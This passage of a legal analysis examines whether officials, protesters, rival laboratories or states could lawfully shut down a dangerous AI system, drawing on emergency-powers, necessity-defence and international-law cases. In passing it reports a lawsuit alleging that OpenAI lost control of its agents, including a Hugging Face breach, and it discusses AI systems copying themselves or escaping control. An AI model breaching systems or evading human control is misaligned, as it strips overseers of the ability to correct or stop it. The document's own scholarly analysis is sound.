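If the public condemns the act, the officials may lose their jobs, go to prison or pay damages. If it approves, the legislature can pass an act of indemnity, which protects the officials from liability. Prosecutors can also decline to charge them, a jury can acquit them, a president can pardon them, and voters can re-elect the leader responsible. Officials cannot know beforehand whether the public will approve, and Gross relies on that uncertainty to deter them in all but the gravest cases. Approval does not automatically make the act lawful, and the victim may still receive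 compensation.

The best historical example is Captain George Little of the US Navy. During hostilities with France, Congress allowed the president to order the seizure of ships sailing *to* French ports. President Adams's order also covered ships sailing *from* them, and Little captured a Danish-flagged ship leaving a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages, even though he had followed the president's order. Congress later repaid him. General Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine for contempt after he jailed a judge in New Orleans in 1815, and Congress refunded it 29 years later.

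Someone willing to break one law may also ignore the duty to confess. Even Gross's hero, Thomas Jefferson, used a private letter to acknowledge his belief that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the Constitution. Approval can also become routine. Gross concedes that the US government almost always pays when courts find its officials liable. And nothing in the model limits what a frightened public may approve. Gross answers that no constitution can save people who have stopped caring about liberty. That is true, but it is not much help to a minority whom the majority is happy to sacrifice.

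The threat of punishment has weakened for US presidents since Gross wrote. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The energy secretary has no such immunity, but the president who wanted the shutdown could issue a pardon.

### The steel seizure

In 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers called a national strike for 9 April. President Truman believed the strike would endanger the troops, and a few hours before it began he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no particular statute. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. When the companies sued, a government lawyer told the trial judge that courts could not control a president's emergency powers, according to Milestone Documents' *Youngstown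 Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. This came close to claiming a state of exception, and the judge rejected it. The Supreme Court heard the case in May and ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed the seizure. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. It had provided other tools, including a power to delay a strike for 80 days, which Truman chose not to use.

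The government complained that one seizure procedure was too slow for the crisis. Justice Tom Clark pointed out that the government had not tried another, and that in 1918 officials had served a compulsory order on a Pennsylvania factory and seized the factory the same day. The energy secretary should have to prove that the lawful routes were too slow.

*Youngstown* leaves more room for action in an AI emergency than the result suggests. Encyclopedia.com's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* notes that only two justices in the majority, Black and Douglas, insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Clark thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's power depends on how grave the crisis is. Burton expressly left open what a president might do about an imminent invasion or attack. The three dissenters would have upheld the seizure.

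Under Jackson's opinion, the one later courts have followed most, presidential power is strongest when Congress supports the president, weakest when the president acts against Congress's will, and uncertain when Congress is silent. Shutting down a rogue AI system probably falls in the uncertain group for now. If Congress voted down the AI Kill Switch Act and a president ordered a shutdown anyway, the president would be in much the same position as Truman.

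The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* argues that *Youngstown* does not prevent a president from placing government directors on the boards of AI companies, because steel was only a material the government needed, whereas advanced AI might threaten the state itself. This distinction helps bring AI within Burton's reservation about attacks, but it does not answer Black, whose opinion depended on the source of the president's power, not on the danger of the product. The article adds that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. A president who did so would be relying on Schmitt rather than on a constitutional argument.

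### A defence is not a permission

In the 1990s Israel's General Security Service interrogated terrorism suspects under directives that allowed "moderate physical pressure" when it was immediately necessary to save lives. Interrogators shook suspects violently, or tied them for hours to low, tilted chairs with sacks over their heads and loud music playing. One man died after they shook him. The danger was real, as attacks had killed 121 people in under two and a half years. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), the state argued before Israel's Supreme Court that the necessity defence would protect an interrogator who forced a suspect to reveal the location of a bomb. It reasoned that if the act was no crime, superiors could authorise it in advance.

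The court disagreed. It was willing to assume that an interrogator on trial could raise the defence, and even that a bomb set to explode in a few weeks might count as an imminent danger if the explosion was certain and there was no other way to prevent it. But it held that the defence covers one person's improvised response to an unpredictable event, so standing rules for a situation that officials expect to recur need a statute instead.

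By the same reasoning, the energy secretary could not issue a directive telling agents to raid data centres whenever a testing institute raised the alarm. The secretary might escape punishment for one improvised shutdown, but could not base a policy on that possibility.

The court left it to parliament to decide whether to authorise such methods by law, within constitutional limits. It also allowed the attorney general to adopt guidelines on when not to prosecute, as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Supreme Court* explains. These guidelines can in effect permit the methods, because interrogators learn in advance what will go unpunished. In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), a man who said interrogators had tortured him challenged the authorities' handling of his case, and the court ruled against him. If officials expect this outcome, the uncertainty that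 Gross relies on disappears.

### The hijacked airliner

In 2005 Germany's parliament passed a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a plane if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Parliament had in mind the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a case from January 2003, when an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banks and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. Police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that the man was confused and acting alone, and he later landed without resisting arrest. AviationPros' *Germany's Highest Court Overturns Law Allowing Gov't to Shoot Down Hijacked Airliners* reports that a group of lawyers and a flight captain challenged the law.

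The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the power void on two grounds. One was a lack of authority. The constitution let the armed forces help in disasters but not, the court held, with military weapons. In an emergency that crossed state borders, the whole cabinet also had to decide, and the court refused to let urgency shift that decision to one minister. (In 2012 the court's full bench relaxed the ban on military weapons for catastrophic situations.)

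The court's other ground was human dignity. If the state killed innocent passengers to save people on the ground, it would treat them as mere objects, even though they might have only minutes to live. The minister also couldn't be sure they were about to die, since pilots and cabin crew told the court that anyone deciding from the ground would be relying largely on suspicion.

The court held that human dignity did not rule out shooting down an aircraft that was unmanned or carried only the attackers. Servers have no passengers, so the judgment does not in principle rule out destroying them. But the court also accepted that the air force should not fire when falling debris was certain to kill people in a densely populated area. Patients who depend on a hospital system in the same data centre are more like people living under the flight path. By the same logic, the energy secretary would first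 have to find out who else relies on the building.

The court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, which leaves some room for Gross's model. It also left open whether the state may demand more of its citizens when an attack aims to destroy the state and its legal order. That question might arise if an AI system threatened to end human control of government, but it would not arise if the system were merely copying itself.

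### If the energy secretary orders the shutdown anyway

Under Gross's model, the secretary would have to announce that no law authorised the order, and could not take the more tempting course of claiming to have followed a vaguely suitable statute. The company could immediately use this admission to challenge the order in court. The secretary would also have to publish the reasons for the order, including as much of the institute's evidence as was safe to release, and then accept the judgment of Congress, prosecutors and voters. Arranging a pardon beforehand would defeat the purpose of submitting to that judgment.

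To judge the shutdown fairly, the public would need to find out whether the danger was real, which is difficult because a successful shutdown removes the best evidence. If nothing terrible happens, supporters will credit the secretary and critics will say nothing would have happened anyway. The agents should therefore preserve the logs, and perhaps a sealed copy of the system for independent experts to examine. Keeping a copy is itself risky, so someone outside the department should hold it.

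An ordinary power cut is mostly reversible. If Congress refuses to approve it, the utility can reconnect the building and the government can pay for the losses, much as it paid for Captain Little's mistake. If the harm is permanent, for example because agents have erased the only copy of a company's model or a patient has died, Congress can still use ratification to decide who bears the blame and the cost and whether the act should serve as a precedent, but it cannot reverse the choice the secretary made on the public's behalf.

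This loss is greatest if the official's remedy is itself a powerful AI system, as in variant 4. Gross's model depends on the public still being able to say no, but a government that has released a system to disable its rivals everywhere may control so much by the time of the vote that nobody can safely vote against it.

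## Does the criminal-law necessity defence protect people who act on their own to stop AI?

In variant 3, a private person or a rival laboratory acts without official authority to stop the AI system. An energy secretary who breaks the law can hope for an act of indemnity, but a private person will probably have to persuade a criminal court. Activists have already tried to raise the necessity defence in cases about AI. In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired college teacher, over a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters. Her lawyer had planned to argue that the blockade was necessary to prevent a greater harm.

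### What a defendant has to prove

California's necessity defence comes from court decisions, which the state's standard jury instructions condense into six requirements. The defendant has to prove that each is more likely true than not. Section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code has a shorter version that is in some ways more generous to defendants.

| Issue | California | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
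| Imminent harm | The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | No separate requirement, but the defendant must believe the act is necessary |
| Legal alternatives | There was no adequate legal alternative | No separate requirement, but an easy lawful solution suggests the act was unnecessary |
| Balance of harms | The act created no greater danger than the one it avoided | The harm avoided is greater than the harm the broken law aims to prevent |
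| Belief | The defendant believed the act was necessary, and a reasonable person would have agreed (two of the six points) | The defendant believed it; a reckless or negligent mistake removes the defence only for crimes that require no more than recklessness or negligence |
| Contribution to the danger | The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Reckless or negligent contribution removes the defence for the same limited group of crimes |

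A sincere protester who carelessly misjudges the danger would lose the defence in California. Under the Code, that mistake would not by itself defeat the defence to a trespass charge, because trespass is normally an intentional crime, but the court would still decide which harm was worse.

A jury may never consider the necessity defence. The judge first decides whether there is enough evidence on every element for a reasonable jury to accept it. If there isn't, the judge can exclude the evidence and refuse to instruct the jury on necessity.

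Courts have been especially unwilling to extend the defence to killing. In 1884 two English sailors, Dudley and Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy after nearly three weeks adrift in a lifeboat. The court convicted them of murder, partly because it saw no safe way to let people decide for themselves whose life to sacrifice. (The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison.)

Someone who attacks an AI executive would therefore have almost no chance of succeeding with a necessity defence. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that two protest groups condemned the attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman in April 2026. The suspect's lawyers pointed to a mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Such a crisis might help excuse an attack, but it would not make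 the attack the lesser evil, as necessity requires.

### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI, one of those two groups, is a small organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent global ban on developing artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. In September and October 2024, its members blocked a road outside one OpenAI office and twice blocked the entrance to another. Stop AI announced that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter would go on trial in January 2025 over these blockades. They planned to argue that their actions were justified because OpenAI "is building something that could kill everyone".

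No trial took place then, and the blockades continued. On 22 February 2025 Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's headquarters. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* quotes him claiming a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat to people's lives. Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of the door.

OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), officers told the protesters that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so it was hard to argue that the blockade had interrupted any dangerous work. Prosecutors could also point to the sidewalk as an obvious legal alternative,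 at least if the aim was to draw attention.

The defence wanted Altman to testify. Kaufmyn cited his remark that the worst outcome of AI could be "lights out for all of us", which would help show that her fear was reasonable. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. According to Futurism, the office said it had already tried to serve him at his company's headquarters and through its online portal. Altman's lawyers objected, and the court quashed the subpoena in December.

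By then the group of defendants was breaking up. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. OpenAI locked down its offices the same day because of threats that the authorities attributed to him. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member and that it feared he might get a weapon. He had not reappeared by the following June. Police arrested Reichstadter again in December for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. He was free by June, when he spoke at a press conference before the trial, but Kaufmyn was the only defendant tried.

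### Did the jury consider necessity?

When Kaufmyn's trial began, the court had not decided whether she could use the necessity defence. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, intended to argue it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if he did not.

Judge Michael Begert did allow some expert evidence, and Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about unchecked AI development, testified for the defence. But the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said Begert then dismissed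 the first count because of free-speech concerns. Kaufmyn received 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and was ordered to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

It is unclear whether Begert instructed the jury on necessity. Neither the prosecutor's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report of the sentence mentions an instruction. A report by the Israeli outlet ynet, *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), states that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law. That would suggest the jurors considered the question, but the account is second-hand and doesn't describe the judge's instructions. The verdict doesn't show whether Begert gave the instruction, since the jurors may have rejected the defence or never had the option of accepting it.

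Russell's appearance doesn't show that Kaufmyn's jury was allowed to consider necessity, because a judge can hear evidence for the defence and still refuse to instruct the jury on it. This happened in Washington State in 2016, at the trial of five climate activists who had blocked an oil train. The judge let their experts testify but then ruled that the activists had legal alternatives, and told the jury not to consider necessity. The jury convicted them of trespass and acquitted them of obstructing the train. Kaufmyn's conviction is therefore poor evidence that jurors reject necessity claims about AI.

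Begert was at least more receptive to Russell than the federal judge in Elon Musk's civil lawsuit against OpenAI, who excluded testimony about extinction scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. But Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's conduct as a company, whereas a necessity defence depends directly on how dangerous OpenAI's technology is.

Prosecutors could not have appealed an acquittal in the Stop AI case, but the verdict would not have bound other courts. OpenAI could still have sued the next group of protesters or asked the police to remove them.

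### What happened in the climate cases

Before he turned to AI, Reichstadter campaigned on climate change and went on hunger strike over it in Miami in 2022, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Climate activists have tested the necessity defence much more often than AI activists, and American judges have usually barred it.

Federal judges in California and neighbouring states must follow *United States v. Schoon* (1991), in which an appeals court held that necessity is never available for "indirect" civil disobedience, where protesters break a law other than the one they object to. About 30 people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest against American aid to El Salvador. They chanted, splashed fake blood on the walls and disrupted the office's work. The court reasoned that a lawful government policy does not count as a harm under the defence, that disrupting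 a tax office could not stop the aid, and that protesters could always petition Congress.

Kaufmyn's protest was indirect in this sense because she was not protesting the law of trespass. But a California court trying state charges does not have to follow *Schoon*, and part of the reasoning in *Schoon* applies poorly to AI. The Tucson protesters objected to a decision by Congress, while Stop AI objected to a private company that Congress had neither ordered to build superintelligence nor told to stop.

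Defendants find it harder to rebut the argument that they had legal alternatives. In 2008 Tim DeChristopher bid about $1.8 million that he did not have at an auction of oil and gas leases on public land in Utah. The trial judge barred the necessity defence, and an appeals court agreed in 2012 because he could have sued instead. Environmental groups had done so, and a judge had temporarily blocked many of the leases.

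Some state judges have been more willing to let a jury decide. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016, after decades of lawful environmental work. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity. In 2021, Washington's Supreme Court ruled in the case of a pastor who had blocked coal and oil trains. It accepted that repeated failure by lawful means could be enough to let a jury consider necessity. In Boston in 2018, a judge found 13 pipeline protesters not responsible because of necessity, but this was not a criminal acquittal because prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions.

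English judges have narrowed the defences that protesters can use since 2008, when a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted a power station's chimney. The activists had argued that they were protecting property elsewhere from climate change. According to Just Stop Oil (2026), a climate campaign, a judge in Oxford ruled out the defences of proportionality and belief that the owner would have consented before the trial of two supporters who had sprayed paint on a university building. Neither is the same as necessity, but all these defences let protesters explain to a jury why they acted.

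### Are AI protesters in a better position?

Protesters who plead necessity usually have the most trouble showing that they had no legal alternative, and AI protesters have plenty. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a November 2026 lawsuit by four nonprofits against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI the same month over the Hugging Face incident, alleging that the company had lost control of its agents at least 80 times. If that allegation is true, it makes fear of AI more reasonable, but the lawsuit also shows that public authorities can act. Both cases came after the 2025 blockade, but Stop AI could have looked for a lawyer then.

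Kaufmyn came close to accepting that politics is an alternative when she said after her sentencing that Stop AI would turn its attention to San Francisco's legislators because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". California courts have recognised that a defendant need not go to the authorities if there is no time or if it would be futile. Activists might argue that lawmakers move too slowly, but losing a political argument is not normally enough to show futility.

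Imminence is also hard to establish. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke in Kaufmyn's support, said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". A gunman could fire at any moment, but Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk of extinction within one to three years. A court may accept that a danger can require action before it arrives, but it would still want to know why the action had to happen that Saturday.

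The blockade also had little prospect of preventing the harm. OpenAI's models run in data centres, so locking an office door does not switch them off. Reichstadter defended the blockades by saying that they had "gotten attention around the world". That may be a good reason to protest, but it means the blockades could work only by persuading other people to act. Kaufmyn also listed surveillance, job losses and the use of AI in Gaza among her reasons, in a statement from jail to Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. These reasons make the blockade look more like a general protest than an attempt to avert one emergency.

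AI cases could be stronger than climate cases in one respect. Climate change has millions of sources, so closing one valve has a tiny effect. If one company were about to release a catastrophically dangerous system, stopping that company might avert the whole harm. The blockade of OpenAI did not target such a system, but somebody in variant 3 would.

### Breaking into the data centre

Suppose a private person in variant 3 reads the testing institute's report, breaks into the data centre and shuts down the servers. This person has a much better case than Kaufmyn, because the shutdown acts directly on the machines and the intruder's belief is based on the institute's report, not just private fear.

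The defence could still fail on the balance of harms. A jury would weigh a definite burglary against an uncertain danger, and the break-in may do more harm than good if copies of the AI are already running elsewhere or if hospitals use the same servers.

The intruder would also have to explain why they did not call the police, the data centre's owner or a government office first. A person who had called all of them that night and got no help would have a much stronger claim than one who went straight to the building. The Brown University study of power cuts would support the intruder's claim, because it found that officials could not lawfully disconnect a dangerous system quickly. But the authorities may already be working in secret to contain the system, and an intruder could interrupt that effort or destroy the evidence needed to find the other copies.

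Someone who hacks the servers remotely instead of breaking in can still be prosecuted. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit under California's computer crime statute, Penal Code section 502, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission, and a good motive does not count as permission. Federal prosecutors might also bring charges, and the necessity defence is less secure in federal court. In a 2001 case about medical cannabis, the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal judges can recognise a necessity defence that Congress has not enacted.

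### A laboratory that disables its rival's AI

A rival laboratory might use its own AI to do the hacking. Some writers on AI risk call a sufficiently large intervention of this kind a "pivotal act". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term in *AGI Ruin* (2022) for an act that prevents everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His deliberately extreme example is using a system to destroy all the specialised chips that AI developers use. A company that did this would carry out a stabilizing deployment on its own authority.

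A lawyer for the laboratory could point out that even *Schoon* listed destroying property to stop a fire from spreading among the traditional uses of necessity. The lawyer could also argue that legislators did not write the burglary and hacking laws with human extinction in mind, and that no sensible legislature would want people to obey those laws if extinction were the result. The laboratory may be the only body with a system fast enough to stop the danger, and it might be too late by the time a court understood the evidence. The lawyer could add that the defence would not let the laboratory do whatever it liked, because its managers would still have to justify themselves to a jury and would go to prison if they failed.

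This argument is persuasive for a sudden escape that leaves only minutes to respond, but a pivotal act would probably take months to prepare. During that time the laboratory could show its evidence to the government, ask a judge for an urgent order or warn Congress. Official action can be fast, as the June order against Anthropic worked within hours. A company that spends those months secretly preparing an attack would struggle to claim that it had no legal alternative. Israel's Supreme Court made a related point about officials, holding that the defence covers an improvised response but not a standing policy.

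The laboratory might answer, perhaps reasonably, that the government would not listen, or would seize its technology and use it badly. But if the government has heard the evidence and decided not to act, the laboratory is asking a jury to let a private company overrule that decision. If Congress passes the AI Kill Switch Act, prosecutors could also argue that legislators have considered the danger and given the shutdown power to a government department. The Act might still leave the defence available in some emergencies, but it would make a planned corporate operation much harder to defend.

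The laboratory's record would also count against it. If it had raced its rival to build more powerful systems, a California jury might find that it had substantially contributed to the emergency. If its AI damaged hospitals or other companies, it could not defend against their civil claims by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. California's Civil Code has barred that defence since January 2026 for defendants who developed or used the AI.

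A laboratory would have its best chance of succeeding with the defence if it did something much smaller. Suppose its engineers see a rival's system spreading, alert the rival and the authorities, and get no answer. They block one server for an hour while they keep trying to reach someone, preserve the logs, and hand over control as soon as an official responds. A jury might well accept that as necessary. But once someone with legal authority had responded, the engineers would need a new justification for each further server they disabled.

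## When does international law accept necessity from a state that breaks its obligations?

If state A disables the servers in state B, as in variant 2, and B complains, A will have to defend its action under the law of state responsibility rather than before a jury. This law governs what happens when one state breaks an obligation to another. A's plea of necessity must meet the conditions in Article 25.

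International courts treat Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility as a statement of customary law, so they apply it even though the Articles are not a treaty and no state has ratified them. The UN General Assembly only commended the Articles to the attention of governments in 2001.

### The conditions

Under Article 25, a state "may not" invoke necessity "unless" it meets every condition in the article. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in its commentary that it chose this negative wording to show that the plea is exceptional and to guard against abuse.

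The act must protect an essential interest. The Commission did not list such interests, because what counts as essential depends on the circumstances, but it notes that states have pleaded necessity to protect the environment, the safety of civilians and the existence of the state itself. The interest can also belong to the international community as a whole, so a government may in principle plead necessity when a danger threatens everyone.

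A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. The state has to establish the peril objectively, so fear of a possible danger is not enough. The International Law Commission accepts that experts often disagree about environmental risks or the safety of large structures. Some uncertainty about the future does not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril.

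Breaking the obligation must also be the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient, and the alternatives include working with other states or through an international organisation. The plea also does not cover anything beyond what is strictly necessary. For example, a government that closes a shipping lane for a month to deal with a danger that lasts a week has no defence for the other three weeks.

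The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. The acting state's interest must outweigh theirs on a reasonable assessment of all the interests, not just in that state's own opinion.

A state that meets all these conditions still cannot rely on necessity if the obligation itself excludes it. Some treaties on the conduct of war exclude it expressly. Others exclude it by implication, because governments wrote them for times of extreme danger and so cannot cite that danger as a reason to ignore them.

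The other is that the state contributed to the situation. According to the commentary, the contribution must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's work on the subject in the 1970s, had wanted to require that the peril be entirely beyond the state's control, a test few pleas could have met. But the legal scholar Robert Sloane points out in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* that the softer rule is hard to apply, because in an interdependent world a state has nearly always contributed to its own crisis in some way. It is also unclear whether the contribution has to be blameworthy.

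### Limits and costs

Under Article 26, necessity never excuses the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law allows no exceptions. The International Law Commission names the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, racial discrimination, crimes against humanity and torture, as well as the right to self-determination. A state therefore cannot plead necessity for torturing a prisoner, however terrible the disaster it was trying to prevent. The ban on aggression is one reason necessity is a poor defence for an armed attack.

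Under Article 27, the obligation survives a plea of necessity, so the state must resume performing it as the danger fades, in part if it cannot yet do so in full. The article leaves open whether the state must pay for material losses it caused. The Commission thought it impossible to say in general when compensation is due, and expected the acting state to reach an agreement with the states it had harmed. But it saw a good reason for compensation, because without it a state could protect itself by making an innocent state bear the losses.

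### Britain bombs a tanker

In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker, ran aground on rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and spilled large amounts of oil that threatened the English coast. After several remedies failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. A ship on the high seas is normally under the authority of its flag state alone, so Britain needed either Liberia's consent or a defence. No state protested, although the International Law Commission records that the British government gave no legal justification and instead stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had tried everything else first.

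Britain would probably have met every condition in Article 25. The oil was already in the sea and the other methods had failed. The ship was a wreck, so Liberia lost little when Britain destroyed it, and Britain had not caused the accident.

The incident is a weaker precedent than it looks, though. Other governments may have kept quiet out of sympathy, not because they thought Britain had a legal right to act. Sloane adds that states soon agreed a treaty on oil spills, which suggests that they preferred clear rules to the threatened country's own judgment. The 1969 treaty lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution, normally after consulting the ship's flag state. A government in Britain's position would now have limited permission to act and would not need to plead necessity.

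### Hungary abandons a dam

The leading case on necessity arose from a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a linked system of dams on the Danube to generate electricity, improve navigation and protect against floods. The main power plant would be at Gabčíkovo, in what is now Slovakia, and Hungary would build a second dam downstream at Nagymaros. In May 1989 Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, and in October it decided to abandon that dam. It claimed a "state of ecological necessity", saying the project would destroy river wildlife, pollute the groundwater and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

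The International Court of Justice decided the case in September 1997, after Slovakia had taken Czechoslovakia's place. It held that customary law recognises necessity only in exceptional cases, and that the state concerned "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. The Court readily accepted that the region's environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but found that Hungary had not met three other conditions.

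On the first, peril, the Court said that Hungary's uncertainties about the project, however serious, could not by themselves establish that a peril existed. Imminence meant "immediacy" or "proximity" and went "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But the Court added that a distant danger can count as imminent once it is established, at the relevant time, that its distance does not make its arrival "any less certain and inevitable".

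Hungary could not show that. The dangers at Nagymaros depended on how the power plant would be run, and the two governments had not yet agreed on the operating rules. Upstream, around Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Its own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were complete. The Court concluded that the peril was not "sufficiently certain and therefore 'imminent'". Because Hungary would have lost either way, the Court did not decide which side had the better science.

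The Court's qualification would help a low-lying island state that could prove the sea was bound to cover it in 60 years. It offers much less to a government that fears an enormous disaster that may never happen. The Commission's commentary, written four years later, allows somewhat more uncertainty, but it also requires evidence that clearly establishes the peril.

Hungary also had other ways to respond. It could have discharged gravel into the river below Nagymaros to protect the riverbed, and treated river water to supply Budapest with drinking water. Both sides agreed that treatment was possible, and the Court held that the higher cost made no difference. Upstream, Hungary controlled a dam on its own territory that could have regulated part of the flow. Ongoing negotiations might also have changed the project without ending it.

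Finally, Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, and the treaty contained articles on protecting water and nature. In 1983 Hungary asked to slow the works. Early in 1989 it asked to speed them up, and three months later it suspended them. The Court acknowledged that Hungary was going through profound political change that year, but held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if the peril had been real.

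Judge Herczegh (1997), dissenting in *Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project*, found it surprising that the Court treated the ecological risks as already known in 1977 but still uncertain, when Czechoslovak leaders had criticised the project. In his view, the Court should have examined how the treaty's environmental articles would work in practice. The Court's two findings are compatible, since a government can know that a danger is possible without knowing whether it will happen. But together they leave a cautious government in a difficult position, because if it acts early, the peril is too uncertain to support a plea of necessity, and if it carries on until the evidence is clear, its own part in the project may count as contributing to the peril.

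The Court also pointed out that by pleading necessity, Hungary had implied that its conduct would otherwise be unlawful. Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation even if the plea succeeded.

### Why countermeasures are different

Before any court had ruled on the dispute, Czechoslovakia began building a substitute dam on its own territory in November 1991 and diverted most of the Danube's water into the Gabčíkovo system in October 1992. Slovakia later argued, as a fallback, that this was a countermeasure against Hungary's breach of the treaty.

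A state can plead necessity even when the state it injures is entirely innocent. The International Law Commission stresses that the plea does not depend on what the injured state did beforehand. A countermeasure, by contrast, is an act that would normally break an obligation, but which a state may take against another state that has wronged it, to make the wrongdoer comply with the law.

| | Countermeasure | Plea of necessity |
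|---|---|---|
| Has the other state broken the law? | It must have done so | It need not have done anything wrong |
| Purpose | To make the other state comply | To protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril |
| Warning | The acting state must normally ask the other to comply and offer to negotiate, but may take urgent steps to protect its rights | Article 25 sets no procedure, although talks may be a lawful alternative that defeats the plea |
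| Limit on the response | Proportionate to the injury | The only way, without seriously impairing another essential interest |
| When it ends | When the other state complies | When the peril ends |

Czechoslovakia could point to a prior wrong, because Hungary had no right to abandon the works. But the Court rejected this defence and held that Czechoslovakia had also broken the law. Diverting the river was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the Danube's water.

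In variant 2, State A's choice between a countermeasure and necessity would depend on B's conduct. If B has broken an obligation to A, for example by knowingly letting its territory be used to harm A, a countermeasure may be available, and A would not have to prove that disabling the servers is the only way to avert the danger. If B has declined to help but had no duty to help, A can invoke only necessity.

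### One crisis, five tribunals

Tribunals have tested the plea most often in disputes over Argentina's economic collapse. In the 1990s Argentina fixed the peso at one US dollar and attracted foreign investors to its privatised gas industry by letting the companies calculate their tariffs in dollars. In December 2001 the economy broke down. People died in riots, five men held the presidency within two weeks, and the country defaulted on its debt. In January 2002 the government ended the fixed exchange rate and converted the gas tariffs into pesos, which soon lost most of their value.

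Investors brought more than 40 claims against Argentina. Many American companies relied on a 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Under Article XI, the treaty does not preclude measures necessary to maintain public order or protect a state's "essential security interests". Argentina invoked both this clause and the general plea of necessity. Five of the cases show how far the results diverged.

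| Case | Did the tribunal accept Argentina's defence? | What happened on review |
|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | No | A committee criticised the reasoning in 2007 but left the damages in place |
| LG&E (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months | No annulment |
| Enron (2007) | No | A committee annulled the ruling on necessity in 2010 |
| Sempra (2007) | No | A committee annulled the award in 2010 |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Yes, for most of the claim, under Article XI | A committee upheld the award in 2011 |

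The tribunals in CMS and LG&E looked at the same events under the same treaty, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both. The CMS tribunal thought the crisis was severe but fell short of total economic and social collapse. It noted that economists disagreed about what else Argentina could have done, and concluded that other means were available. It also found that years of government policy had contributed substantially to the crisis. It ordered Argentina to pay CMS $133 million.

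The LG&E tribunal found that Argentina had been in a state of necessity from 1 December 2001 to 26 April 2003, and owed the investors nothing for that period. It accepted that the government could have designed its recovery plan in various ways, but held that some economy-wide response was the only way to deal with the crisis. On contribution, it said the investors had not proved that Argentina caused the crisis. So the two tribunals differed on how bad a crisis must be, how strictly to read "the only way", and who has to prove contribution, none of which is clearly settled by Article 25.

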